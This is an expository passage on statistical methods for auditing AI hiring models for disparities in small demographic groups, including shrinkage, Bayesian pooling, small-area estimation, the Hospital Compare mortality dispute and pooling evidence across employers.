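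Merging small groups fails when their disparities run in opposite directions. Suppose the model invites 96 of 160 applicants from the largest group (60%), 16 of 20 from group C (80%) and 8 of 20 from group D (40%). If the employer merges C and D into "other", the new category has 24 invitations for 40 applicants, which is also 60%, and the report no longer shows either disparity.

Looking at one attribute at a time also merges groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that accepts only Black men and White women, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

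| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can reject every Black woman and every White man and still show no disparity in separate audits by race and by sex.

The label "other" can also hide a specific group. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) cites a finding that 97% of people who chose "other" as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic. An auditor who adds several small groups to that category would mostly measure how the model treats Hispanic people. It is safest to decide which groups to merge, and state why, before seeing the results, because an operator that tries enough combinations will probably find one that looks fair.

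### Weighting a gap by the group's size

Kearns and colleagues wanted to audit a very large number of overlapping groups. They could not require fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it gets wrong. They therefore considered only groups that a limited set of rules can define from protected attributes, such as combinations of race and sex. Some of these groups are still too small for reliable estimates, so the researchers gave smaller groups less weight. They multiplied the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and required the result to stay below a limit.

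The weighting also allows the model to treat small groups much worse. With a limit of 0.01, the rule works out as follows:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| Less than 1% | Any gap |

Like New York's 2% exclusion, the rule depends on a group's share of applicants rather than the number of people in it. An employer with 200,000 applicants could reject every member of a group of 1,900 (0.95%) and still pass. Ferrara and colleagues compared the weighted scores with their own significance tests on two standard datasets and found that no single limit separated the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

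Himmelreich and colleagues add that the weighting can discourage an operator from collecting data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group's members and for 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the operator collects more cases from the group until it makes up 20% of the data, and nothing else changes, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. In experiments on two datasets, adding data from a small group made the score worse for every small group they examined. Results on two other datasets were more mixed but mostly in the same direction.

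One proposed alternative is to set the same minimum standard for every group and judge the model by the lowest plausible performance in any of them. More data usually helps because it narrows the range of plausible performance. But the result can depend on one tiny group. In one credit dataset, the models were right about two-thirds of the time for a group of two young men, and the lower end of the range was 12%. An operator could raise that figure by finding more people like them, but this is unlikely if it sees only two such applicants a year.

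## Can a small group borrow information from other groups?

An employer that drops, merges or downweights its small groups loses some of the little information it has about them. Partial pooling keeps every group and estimates each one's rate from both its own results and those of the other groups. These estimates are usually much closer to the truth than the raw rates. But they depend on an assumption about how much groups differ, and in a group of 30 people that assumption can determine whether the model looks fair.

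### A weighted average

In an average year, the model invites 13.5 of group B's 30 applicants, or 45%. No real year can contain half an invitation, but the average keeps the arithmetic simple. The model invites 60% of everyone else, so an analyst with no data on group B might have predicted 60% for it too. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two figures:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

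w = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The sampling variance, or noise in a group's own rate, is 0.00825 for group B. The between-group variance measures how far true rates typically lie from their predicted values. If they lie far away, the other groups provide little information about group B, and its own data get most of the weight. The prediction gets most of the weight when true rates are close to their predicted values or the group is tiny. This pulls the estimate towards the predicted value, which statisticians call shrinkage.

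Suppose true rates typically differ from 60% by about five points. The between-group variance is then 0.05², or 0.0025, and w is 0.0025/0.01075, or 23%. The estimate for group B is 23% of the way from 60% to 45%, which is about 56.5%.

The employer would get the same figure by adding 100 imaginary applicants to group B and assuming that the model invited 60 of them. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar shortcut, adding a chosen number of favourable and unfavourable outcomes to each group's counts.

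Shrinkage also reduces the exaggerated gaps that come from comparing many groups. In the earlier example with ten groups of 20, a fair model's observed rates ran from 45% to 80%. Under the same five-point assumption, w is 17% for each group, and shrinkage cuts the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 35 points to six.

### How the assumption can decide the verdict

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what they believe before seeing the new data. Here the prior is a bell curve centered on 60% with a standard deviation of five points. Combining it with the data gives the posterior, which represents what they should believe afterwards. The posterior's variance is w times the sampling variance, so its standard deviation is 4.4 points, about half the 9.1 points of noise in the raw rate.

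The employer can use the posterior to calculate the chance that group B's true rate is below 48%, which is four-fifths of 60%. The table shows how this chance depends on the prior, assuming the 60% is exact.

| Typical spread of true rates | Weight on group B's own data | Estimate for group B | Chance that the true rate is below 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 59.3% | Almost zero |
| 5 points | 23% | 56.5% | 3% |
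| 10 points | 55% | 51.8% | 29% |
| 15 points | 73% | 49.0% | 45% |
| No pooling | 100% | 45.0% | 63% |

A manager would probably close the file at 3% but not at 45%, even though the 30 applicants are the same. In the earlier cost example, a $4,000 review was worthwhile if the chance of a serious gap was above 20%. The chance in the table passes 20% when the spread is a little over eight points, so two reasonable analysts could easily disagree about whether to pay for the review.

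Waiting for more data would not settle the matter soon. If the employer collected ten years of records and group B's rate was still 45%, the chance that the true rate was below 48% would be 39% under the five-point prior and 81% under the 15-point prior.

### Where the spread comes from

An employer with only two groups can't estimate the spread from its own records, because it has only one gap. It has to assume a value or take one from elsewhere. SureMap, for example, takes it from other employers that use the same model.

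With more groups, an analyst can estimate the spread from the observed rates after subtracting the sampling noise. Empirical Bayes methods put that single estimate into the formula. These methods are also useful to developers of educational tests when they compare an AI system's marks with human marks and some groups of test takers are too small to assess separately. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites recent work that applies empirical Bayes to this comparison.

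A single estimate of the spread between groups can be badly wrong. In the example with ten groups of 20, the noise-corrected variance was zero. Putting zero into the formula gives w = 0, so every group's estimate becomes 60%, even for the group in which the model invited only nine of 20 people. The ten results are consistent with identical groups, but also with a true spread of up to about 16 points, a range that includes all four spreads in the table above, from 2 points to 15.

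Hierarchical Bayes methods treat the spread as unknown too, giving it a prior and averaging the results over all plausible values. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) states that this generally produces more reliable intervals than using a single estimate of the spread. With only a few groups, the result still depends on the prior for the spread, so an assumption is still needed.

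### Predicting a group's rate from its attributes

So far every group has had the same predicted rate, but a better prediction would use what the analyst knows about each group. Official statisticians developed this idea for small-area estimation, which produces figures for places or groups that a survey barely covers. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau needed income estimates for places with fewer than 1,000 residents. They predicted each place's average income from information such as tax records and county averages, then combined the prediction with the place's own survey result. The Fay–Herriot model has two parts:

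observed rate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = prediction from known characteristics + the group's own deviation

The between-group variance is now the variance of the groups' deviations from the prediction. A better prediction makes this variance smaller, so the group can gain more from pooling.

Without information borrowed from other groups, results for a small group often go unpublished. The main US survey of school achievement reports a group's average score in a state only if the sample includes at least 62 students from that group. Yavuz and Kaplan note that in some years this rule has left more than 40 states without a figure for American Indian and Alaska Native students.

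An analyst can predict how a model treats an intersectional group from how it treats people with each of the group's attributes. For women over 60, the prediction would draw on how the model treats women and how it treats people over 60. The analyst can then correct the prediction using the group's own data. Such a prediction is useful because intersectional groups can be very small. In the census data used in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018), the smaller of the two sex groups had 9,216 people, but the smallest group defined by sex, nationality and race together had five.

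The hierarchical model starts with a logistic regression, which predicts each group's rate by adding up an effect for each attribute, on a scale that keeps the rate between 0% and 100%. The model lets each group's true rate differ from its prediction, and it estimates from the data how widely the true rates vary around the predictions. The estimate for a group with plenty of data can be far from the prediction, while the estimate for a group of five stays close to it.

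Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression reaches a similar compromise without a prior. For their diabetes patients, the regression has an adjustment for each sex, age band and ethnicity, and another for each of the 32 combinations. It also uses seven facts about each group's patients, such as their average number of previous hospital stays. A penalty discourages large adjustments. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The analyst chooses the penalty by repeatedly fitting the regression to 90% of the data and testing it on the other 10%.

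*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) instead models the scores behind the decisions. The method fits a statistical model to everyone's scores, using each person's group, other characteristics and true outcome. It then simulates many scores for each group and calculates error rates from them. Scores carry more information about each case than yes-or-no decisions do, but the method works only if the system under evaluation produces scores.

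### A Bayesian test that does not borrow

A Bayesian method doesn't have to pool information across groups. Ferrara and colleagues' small-sample test compares one group with everyone else and by default uses a flat prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely. The analyst draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates from the posterior, calculates the gap for each pair, and reports a disparity if the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero.

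This year the employer invited 102 of 170 applicants from group A and 13 of 30 from group B. With a flat prior, there is about a 96% chance that group B's true invitation rate is lower than group A's. This is below the 97.5% needed to report a disadvantage, so the test finds no disparity, and neither does the ordinary two-sided test. The employer still gets a more useful result than the ordinary test gives, including a chance of about two in three that the ratio of group B's true rate to group A's is below four-fifths. But the information still comes only from the employer's own 200 applicants.

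A flat prior isn't neutral in very small groups either, because it works like adding one favourable and one unfavourable prediction to the group. The two girls in the earlier census example both had unfavourable predictions, but the prior raises their group's estimated rate of favourable predictions to one in four, about five points above the rate for everyone else.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors of different strengths based on the training data. The intervals below show how far each group's favourable rate might be from everyone else's.

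| Prior | Group of 2 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 19 points below to 49 above | 18 points below to 18 above |
| Training data, weakest version | 24 points below to 1 above | 20 points below to 5 above |
| Training data, strongest version | 20 points below to level | 16 points below to 1 above |

With the strongest prior, the test nearly reports a disparity from data on two people. For a group of 1,522 people, the choice of prior moved the ends of the interval by less than two points.

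The training data record what people earned, so a prior built from them brings past inequality into the audit. The test might then show a disparity that comes from the history of the labour market rather than from how the model treats the group. An operator who uses such a prior should also publish the result obtained with a flat prior.

### How much accuracy pooling adds

Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods on hospital records for which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a model on a quarter of the records to predict readmission and treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the whole population. They drew samples of 5,000 from this population and estimated six measures for each group, including referral rates and error rates.

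Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James–Stein method all gave much more accurate estimates than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed about equally well, though structured regression tended to do best in the small groups. James–Stein shrinks every group by the same proportion, whereas empirical Bayes shrinks small groups more. Both use simple formulas, which is good news for operators without a statistician, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for either method.

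The improvement in certainty was more modest. On average across groups, the intervals from structured regression were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones. An analyst would need about 56% more cases to narrow an ordinary interval by 20%. This gain is useful, but it is too small to make the estimate for group B precise, because that would require several hundred applicants and the group has 30.

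Herlihy and colleagues also used ordinary, unpenalized regressions to test whether each measure differed between the diabetes groups. They found differences in referral rates but not in false negative rates, for which the intervals stayed wide even with structured regression. They conclude that there were too few cases to tell whether the false negative rates differed, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that the rates were equal.

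Miller and colleagues also found the largest gains in the smallest groups, but their results depended on choosing a suitable statistical model. In some simulations, where the true scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as race and age together, a simple model that only added up separate effects did much worse than no pooling. A more complex model did worse than the simple one when the true pattern was simple. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the model on data it has not seen and using a group's raw results if the model predicts that group's scores badly.

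Their method also produced slightly overconfident intervals. When Herlihy and colleagues tested it, the intervals contained the right answer much less often than they should have. Miller and colleagues add that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, which complicates any estimate of the gap between two groups. An analyst therefore can't calculate the gap's uncertainty as if the two pooled estimates were independent.

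Foulds and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted outcomes for new people in each group. With a tenth of the training data, all the models that shared information between groups predicted a classifier's decisions better than separate counts for each group did. But for actual reoffending in the COMPAS data, plain logistic regression did worse than separate counts. The hierarchical version did slightly better than separate counts because it could depart from the regression's predictions when they were poor. Morina and colleagues call the hierarchical approach elegant but object that it needs careful tuning and more computing.

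Pooling can't make up for counting the same person several times. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers, transcribed by five companies' speech recognition systems. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and sex together seemed to affect error rates beyond their separate effects. They no longer found evidence of this additional effect when they averaged each speaker's results first.

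### When shrinkage hides a badly treated group

The main objection to shrinkage is that it pulls the estimate for a badly treated small group towards the average. Suppose the analyst uses the five-point prior and group B's true rate is 45%. The pooled estimate will average 56.5%, so a 15-point gap will look like 3.5 points. With the 100 imaginary applicants included, the estimate would fall below 48% only if the model invited two or fewer of group B's 30 real applicants.

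The interval around the estimate is misleading too. Over many years, fewer than one in ten of the 95% intervals would include the true 45%. With the 15-point prior, about 95% would.

Pooling can still produce good results in experiments because those results are averages over all groups. With the five-point prior, pooling reduces the typical error for a group of 30 if its true rate is within about 11 points of the prediction, and increases it otherwise. If the prior is correct, about 98% of groups benefit. But the other 2% include the groups that the model treats worst, and finding them is a major reason for the audit.

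An operator that wants a reassuring result could also abuse this method by choosing a narrow prior and describing the method, accurately, as a standard way to improve estimates for small groups. Readers of an audit should therefore check how much weight each group's own data received. If it was 5%, the estimate mostly reflects data from other groups.

### The dispute over small hospitals

American health researchers have argued about this problem since at least 2010. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, ran a website called Hospital Compare that showed what share of each hospital's heart attack patients died within 30 days. The national rate was about 15%. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so their raw death rates were very noisy.

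Medicare's statistical model adjusted for patients' age and medical history, then estimated a separate effect for each hospital. It assumed these effects all came from one bell curve, with the same average for large and small hospitals. A small hospital's estimated effect was therefore close to the national average, whatever the quality of its care.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, tested this approach on data from 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They found that the model underestimated how much worse low-volume hospitals performed, and argued that it should include volume. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, found supporting evidence in more than three million hospital stays for heart attacks, heart failure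 and pneumonia. For all three conditions, higher volume was associated with lower mortality, up to a threshold above which extra volume made no difference.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, conclude that a model was wrong to estimate average risk for small hospitals. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that the estimate was wrong, but small hospitals together had plenty, and their combined death rate was clearly above the national average.

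The researchers used two years of data from 4,289 hospitals to fit several alternatives to Medicare's model, then tested them on the next six months. The simplest lets the average hospital effect change with volume, so that a small hospital's estimate moves towards the average for hospitals of its size. Its predictions were much better than those of Medicare's model. By its estimates, if a patient has a 15% risk of death at one hospital, a similar patient at a hospital with a tenth of the volume has a risk of about 18%. Predictions improved again when the researchers let small hospitals differ more from one another, and when they added staffing levels and the ability to perform certain heart procedures.

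George and colleagues found a second problem in how Medicare turned the model's output into published rates. Medicare compared each hospital's predicted death rate with the rate for the same patients at a typical hospital, so each published rate was based on a different set of patients. This also understated mortality at small hospitals. The researchers recommend predicting each hospital's death rate as if every hospital treated the same patients.

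Including volume gives an excellent small hospital a worse estimate because other small hospitals perform badly. The estimate is still the best guess for a patient who has to choose a hospital today, but it gives a regulator a weak basis for penalising a particular hospital, since much of the evidence is about other hospitals. George and colleagues also don't claim that low volume causes the extra deaths.

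In a bias audit, a pooled estimate is a good guide to which groups the employer should investigate first. To establish that the model disadvantages group B in particular, the employer should rely mainly on group B's own cases.

### Better predictions and wider priors

The hospital dispute suggests that audits could shrink each group's estimate towards those of groups likely to have the same problems. Since models often do worse on people who rarely appear in their training data, a provider could let the predicted error rate depend on how many training cases each group had. A rare group's estimate would then move towards those of other rare groups instead of the overall average. George and colleagues could learn how volume mattered from thousands of hospitals, but an audit with ten groups could estimate such a relationship only roughly, so it would also need a wide prior.

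The shape of the prior also matters. A bell curve gives almost no probability to groups far from the average, so it pulls their estimates strongly toward it. George and colleagues suggest distributions with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy, which allow for occasional extreme cases. Suppose the employer uses a Cauchy prior that, like the five-point bell curve, puts half of all groups within 3.4 points of 60%. Group B's estimate falls from 56.5% to about 55%, and the chance that its true rate is below 48% rises from 3% to about 15%. The two priors treat ordinary groups similarly and differ mainly in how much probability they give to unusual ones.

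Fay and Herriot used a simpler safeguard, keeping the pooled estimate within one standard error of each place's own survey result. For group B, this would limit the estimate to about 54%. The limit makes estimates slightly less accurate on average, but it prevents the prediction from overriding the group's own data.

Yavuz and Kaplan let the amount of pooling vary between characteristics. In a standard small-area model, a characteristic such as race has the same effect on test scores in every state, and only the state's overall level varies. In their model, the effect of each characteristic also varies by state, with its own between-state variance. The model therefore pools an effect more strongly the more similar it is across states. An employer with several departments could use the same idea if sex made little difference to invitations in one department and a large difference in another.

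### Checking the smallest groups

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value. Herlihy and colleagues found good coverage for structured regression, but they averaged it over all 32 groups. An average of 95% could include much lower coverage for one badly treated group, so an auditor should check coverage separately for small and unusual groups.

Yavuz and Kaplan showed how large the problem can be by creating an artificial population of US students, in which they knew every group's true average score. They repeatedly drew samples from ten states with typical patterns and ten with unusual ones. Every group they estimated had fewer than the 62 students required for reporting. Scores had a standard deviation of 40 points.

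| | Standard model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, typical states | 72% | 93% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, unusual states | 50% | 93% |
| Average error in unusual states, groups of more than 30 | 6.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Average error in unusual states, groups of 3 or fewer | 8.5 points | 22.3 points |

For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the standard model's intervals contained the true average 2% of the time. The adaptive model's intervals contained it 95% of the time, and its average error was 7 points, compared with 19 for the standard model.

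The adaptive model's large errors in the tiniest groups are weak evidence for stronger shrinkage, because the artificial population placed those groups' true averages close to the overall average, as the standard model assumes. The standard model would do worse with real groups far from the average. The adaptive model had good coverage and avoided false confidence, but mostly by giving up the benefit of pooling. In this simulation, its estimates were no more precise than those from each group's own data.

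An employer can run a similar test before its audit by simulating 30 applicants from a group with a true rate of 45%, applying the planned method, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the intervals rarely include 45%, the method can't detect the kind of disparity the employer is worried about.

With real data, an employer can use the check that exposed the problem at Hospital Compare, which is to add up the predictions for all small groups and compare the total with what happened. Suppose an employer has 20 groups of ten people, and its pooled estimates predict that the model will invite 118 of next year's 200 applicants from these groups. If the model invites only 90, the estimates were too optimistic about small groups in general, even though no single group has enough cases to show it. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a thousand years.

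### Reporting the probability of harm

A pooled estimate on its own can give false reassurance. With a spread of 10 points, the estimate for group B is 51.8%, above the four-fifths threshold of 48%. An employer that reported only this figure would appear to comply, although there would be a 29% chance that the true rate was below the threshold. The report should give that probability as well as the estimate, and show how both change with the prior.

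In an average year, the employer could write: "The model invited 45% of group B applicants, compared with 60% of others. Depending on how much we assume groups differ, the chance that group B's true rate is below 48% is between 3% and 45%." The employer should choose the range of priors before it sees the results and explain the choice. If its decision to pay for a review depends on which prior in that range it uses, it needs more evidence about group B or better evidence about how much the model's treatment varies between groups.

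## Can operators of the same model pool their evidence?

Other employers that use the same model can supply some of the evidence our employer lacks. If 50 employers of its size combined their records, they would have 1,500 applicants from group B instead of 30. Pooling works well if the model's treatment of the groups is similar across employers. Otherwise, the combined figures can look fair even when every employer has a disparity.

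### What 50 employers can measure

When it worked alone, the employer had to shrink group B's estimate towards group A's 60% and guess the spread of true rates. If fifty employers pool their data, they can use it to estimate both the predicted rate and the spread.

Suppose their combined invitation rate for group B is 45%, and the variance of the individual employers' observed rates is 0.01075. Sampling noise accounts for 0.00825 of this. The remaining 0.0025 corresponds to a standard deviation of five percentage points between employers' true rates. Our employer's estimate then moves towards 45% instead of 60%. In an average year its observed rate is also 45%, and the chance that its true rate is below 48% is about 75%. That chance was 3% with a prediction of 60% and the same standard deviation.

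Even data from fifty small employers give only a rough estimate of the spread. These figures are consistent with a spread of anywhere from zero to about nine points, which would put the chance between 99% and 68%. Any chance in that range would justify a closer look.

Borrowing can also make a fair employer look unfair. If the model invited 60% of group B at one of the 50 employers, that employer's pooled estimate would be about 49%.

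### How SureMap combines operators' results

SureMap, the method by Khodak and colleagues, extends this calculation to many groups at once. Each operator shares only the number of cases in each group, the group's average result and a measure of how much individual results vary. The method treats each average as a true value plus bell-curve noise, with less noise in larger groups.

It then assumes that each group's true value is a sum. For women over 60 at one operator, the sum is:

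true value = centre + overall effect + sex effect + age effect + combination effect

The centre is a typical value for women over 60 across operators. The overall effect moves every group at this operator up or down together. The sex effect applies to all women there, the age effect to everyone over 60, and the combination effect only to women over 60. Each effect has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and a wider curve makes large effects more likely.

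The other operators' averages set the centre. Khodak and colleagues first tried choosing the centre that fitted best, but with five or fewer operators this did worse than ignoring the other operators. With a single operator, the best-fitting centre is that operator's own noisy results. Khodak and colleagues therefore shrink the centre too, using a second prior of the same form.

The remaining task is to choose the widths. SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula from 1981 that estimates how wrong an estimate is without knowing the truth. For one group with a fixed centre, it is:

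estimated squared error = (1 − w)² × (own rate − centre)² − noise + 2 × w × noise

Here w is the weight on the group's own data, and noise is its sampling variance. The result is correct on average but erratic for a single group, so SureMap sums it across groups and operators and picks the widths that give the smallest total. For the 50 employers, the total is smallest when w is 1 − 0.00825/0.01075, or 23%. The shrinkage formula gives the same weight for a five-point spread, but SureMap doesn't require anyone to guess the spread.

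The total gives more weight to errors in larger groups. A 15-point error for a group of 30 counts less than a fifth as much as the same error for a group of 170, so the tuning may suit large groups better than small ones.

Khodak and colleagues compare SureMap with four simpler estimators. Suppose a more selective employer invites 85 of 170 applicants from group A and 12 of 30 from group B, while the rates across all employers are 60% and 45%.

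| Estimator | Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Each group's own rate at this employer | 50% | 40% |
| Pooled | This employer's overall rate for both groups | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Global | Each group's rate across all employers | 60% | 45% |
| Offset | Global rates, shifted to match this employer's overall rate | 51% | 36% |

The pooled estimator assumes no gap, and the global and offset estimators assume that this employer has the same 15-point gap as the other employers. SureMap can reproduce any of the four estimators with suitable settings, so the data determine which one it resembles.

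### How much accuracy other operators add

One test used a model trained on Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The other 49 states and Puerto Rico stood in for operators, each estimating the model's error rate by race, sex and age. When each had only a tenth of its records, SureMap roughly halved the average error of the typical state's estimates compared with the naive estimator, and it improved the estimates for all but two of the 50.

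The second test used a small version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, on 20 collections of recordings grouped by their wording. SureMap's estimates of error rates by age and sex were 2 to 3.5 times as accurate as the naive ones. In both tests, SureMap needed data from only one additional operator to beat every method that used a single operator's data. On the speech data, rival methods needed at least five operators to do so.

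Khodak and colleagues measured accuracy only for groups with at least 40 records in the full data, so the results don't cover the rarest groups. Most of the gain came from the overall effect and the effects of single attributes. The method would therefore help less in detecting a harm specific to older women than one affecting all women.

The main limitation for our employer is that all the simulated operators used the model in the same way. The states differed in their populations, but none had its own cut-off, instructions or recruiter.

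### Borrowing records that have no outcomes

*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) develops a way to evaluate a clinical model using patient records that contain no risk score or outcome. A hospital may have thousands of these records. The paper's example is a model that helped a health system in the American Midwest decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital.

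They wanted each group's false negative rate among patients who would have died or returned to hospital without a transfer. Counting such patients directly leaves very few in a small group, so they rewrote the rate:

group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed patients ÷ group's share of all patients who would do badly)

If the model misses 40% of all patients who would do badly, and a group makes up 4% of those patients but 6% of the ones missed, then the model misses 60% of the patients in that group who would do badly. To calculate the group's share of patients who would do badly, the researchers estimate how likely each patient is to belong to the group, given their medical history. Records without outcomes can help with that step. The method blends a prediction from the outside records with one from the local records, and gives the outside prediction more weight if it improves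 accuracy on the local patients.

This also requires assuming that group membership doesn't help predict a patient's risk once their recorded medical history is known. The assumption fails if a group has worse outcomes for reasons missing from the records, though the method was robust to such failures in the researchers' simulations.

The health system had 3,649 patients with risk scores and 8,449 without. The outside prediction contributed almost nothing, with a weight of only 0.004. The rewritten formula still produced a much narrower interval for Black patients, even though the relevant count included only 11 whom the model had missed. For the roughly 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval ran from 0% to 100%. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore provide better evidence for using local data efficiently than for borrowing outside data. Their outside records also came from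 the same health system, so they did not test borrowing between operators.

### Which disparities carry over

Whether a disparity carries over to another operator depends partly on how the operators measure it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where two settings differ only in how many members of each group have a positive true outcome, such as being able to do the job well. They write a group's favourable rate as:

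favourable rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

Here q is the share of the group with a positive true outcome. Suppose the model invites 80% of good candidates and 30% of the others in both groups. If half of each group's applicants are good candidates, it invites 55% of each group. If the shares at our employer are instead 60% in group A and 30% in group B, it invites 60% of group A and 45% of group B. This matches the employer's gap, even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups.

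Asiaee and Aryan prove that error-rate gaps stay the same under this kind of change, while a useful model with equal favourable rates in one setting will generally have unequal rates in another. Operators can therefore pool evidence about error rates more safely than evidence about favourable rates. But the result requires operators to use the same cut-off, and each group's good candidates to look the same to the model in every setting. The second condition may fail if a warehouse and a bank mean different things by "good".

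In principle, an employer could take the error rates from the provider and estimate q from its own invitations. With 30 applicants from group B, it would estimate q at 30%, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and would still know little about why its gap exists.

A threshold for calling a result unfair in one population may not be valid for another population either. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated decisions in cities where outcomes cluster by neighbourhood for legitimate reasons. A threshold taken from another population flagged up to 21% of fair systems, instead of the intended 5%, and larger samples did not solve this problem. Setting the threshold by simulating a fair system in the audited population reduced the false-positive rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but detection of unfair systems also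 fell, from 27.4% to 22.4%.

### Opposite disparities that cancel out

Suppose two employers use the same model to score the same kinds of applicants. Groups A and B both average 50 points, but the standard deviation is 20 for group A and 10 for group B, perhaps because the model gives people less extreme scores when it has less information about them. One employer invites everyone who scores above 40, and the other invites everyone who scores above 60.

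| | Group A invited | Group B invited |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with a cut-off of 40 | 69% | 84% |
| Employer with a cut-off of 60 | 31% | 16% |
| Both, with equal numbers of applicants | 50% | 50% |

Each employer has a 15-point gap, but the gaps cancel out when the results are combined. Adding thousands more employers with the same two cut-offs would make the combined estimate more precise, but it would still wrongly show no gap. The same thing can happen if one employer's prompt rewards unbroken work experience while another's rewards formal qualifications, or if their recruiters overrule the model in favour of different groups.

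Combining records can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer invites 70% of each group and another invites 30% of each. If 150 of 200 group A applicants but only 75 of 200 group B applicants apply to the first employer, the combined rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating the gap within each employer before averaging.

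To detect gaps that cancel out, the analyst must also test whether the gaps vary more than chance would explain. If two employers the size of ours had 15-point gaps in opposite directions, the test would detect the difference only about 58% of the time. With 50 employers, it would almost always detect the variation if their gaps typically differed from the average by 10 points, but would detect it about a third of the time if they typically differed by five.

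Averages across many positions can hide adverse impact at some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then checked each position separately for a ratio that was below four-fifths and statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions they could test. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

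Sorting positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of these disparities, so "similar jobs" may be too loose a basis for pooling. Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client, using the client's own employees as examples, and only 42 models served more than one employer. Employers that share only a provider therefore have weaker grounds for pooling than employers that share a model.

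Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing every position separately and criticise New York City's official example for merging employers' data. But they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and could test for adverse impact against Black applicants at only 772 of 1,746 positions. For low-volume positions, partial pooling is a reasonable compromise.

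### What shared audits report

Several providers already publish audits that combine their customers' data. Idiro Analytics (2026) audited about 12.5 million applications for Phenom, a recruitment software company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re posted the results. White applicants were selected at 0.87 times the rate of the highest group, and Black applicants at 0.94 times. Sampling noise is negligible with this many applications, but Swiss Re can't learn from the combined results how the tool treats its own applicants.

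Pooled audits also need a common definition of success. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI*, an audit from March 2026, defined success as scoring at or above the median for everyone in the data. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025) used the 46th percentile. An employer may use a different cut-off from either. For the two employers in the example above, a median cut-off would be 50 points, at which the model selects half of each group and the ratio is 1.00.

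Workday instead commissioned an analysis of its own hiring with one of its tools. The analysis covered six months of applications in the New York area for the five job profiles with the most applications, where each group had enough applicants to compare. It therefore left out low-volume jobs, where an employer like ours would most want help. It found no evidence of disparate impact, but Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* warns that results may differ elsewhere because of job requirements, candidate pools, configuration and human review.

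Some providers also have too few cases. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), which covers Eightfold's AI interviewer, used synthetic interviews for its analysis by race because historical data were limited.

### What the provider and the operator should each check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes evaluating a hiring tool from evaluating the process around it. This distinction suggests a way to divide the work.

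| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Do error rates differ between groups on a large set of test cases? | Provider |
| How do the groups' results change with the cut-off? | Provider |
| How much do disparities vary between operators and jobs? | Provider, using operators' figures |
| What do this operator's prompt and cut-off do to its applicants? | Operator, with the provider's tools |
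| Does the recruiter overrule the model more often for one group? | Operator |
| Whom does the operator finally invite? | Operator |

If a provider published results at many cut-offs, each of the two employers above could find its own 15-point gap. The provider should also report how much the gap varies between operators, since an average of two points could come from individual gaps of zero to four or of −15 to 19. It needs to repeat this analysis when it changes the model.

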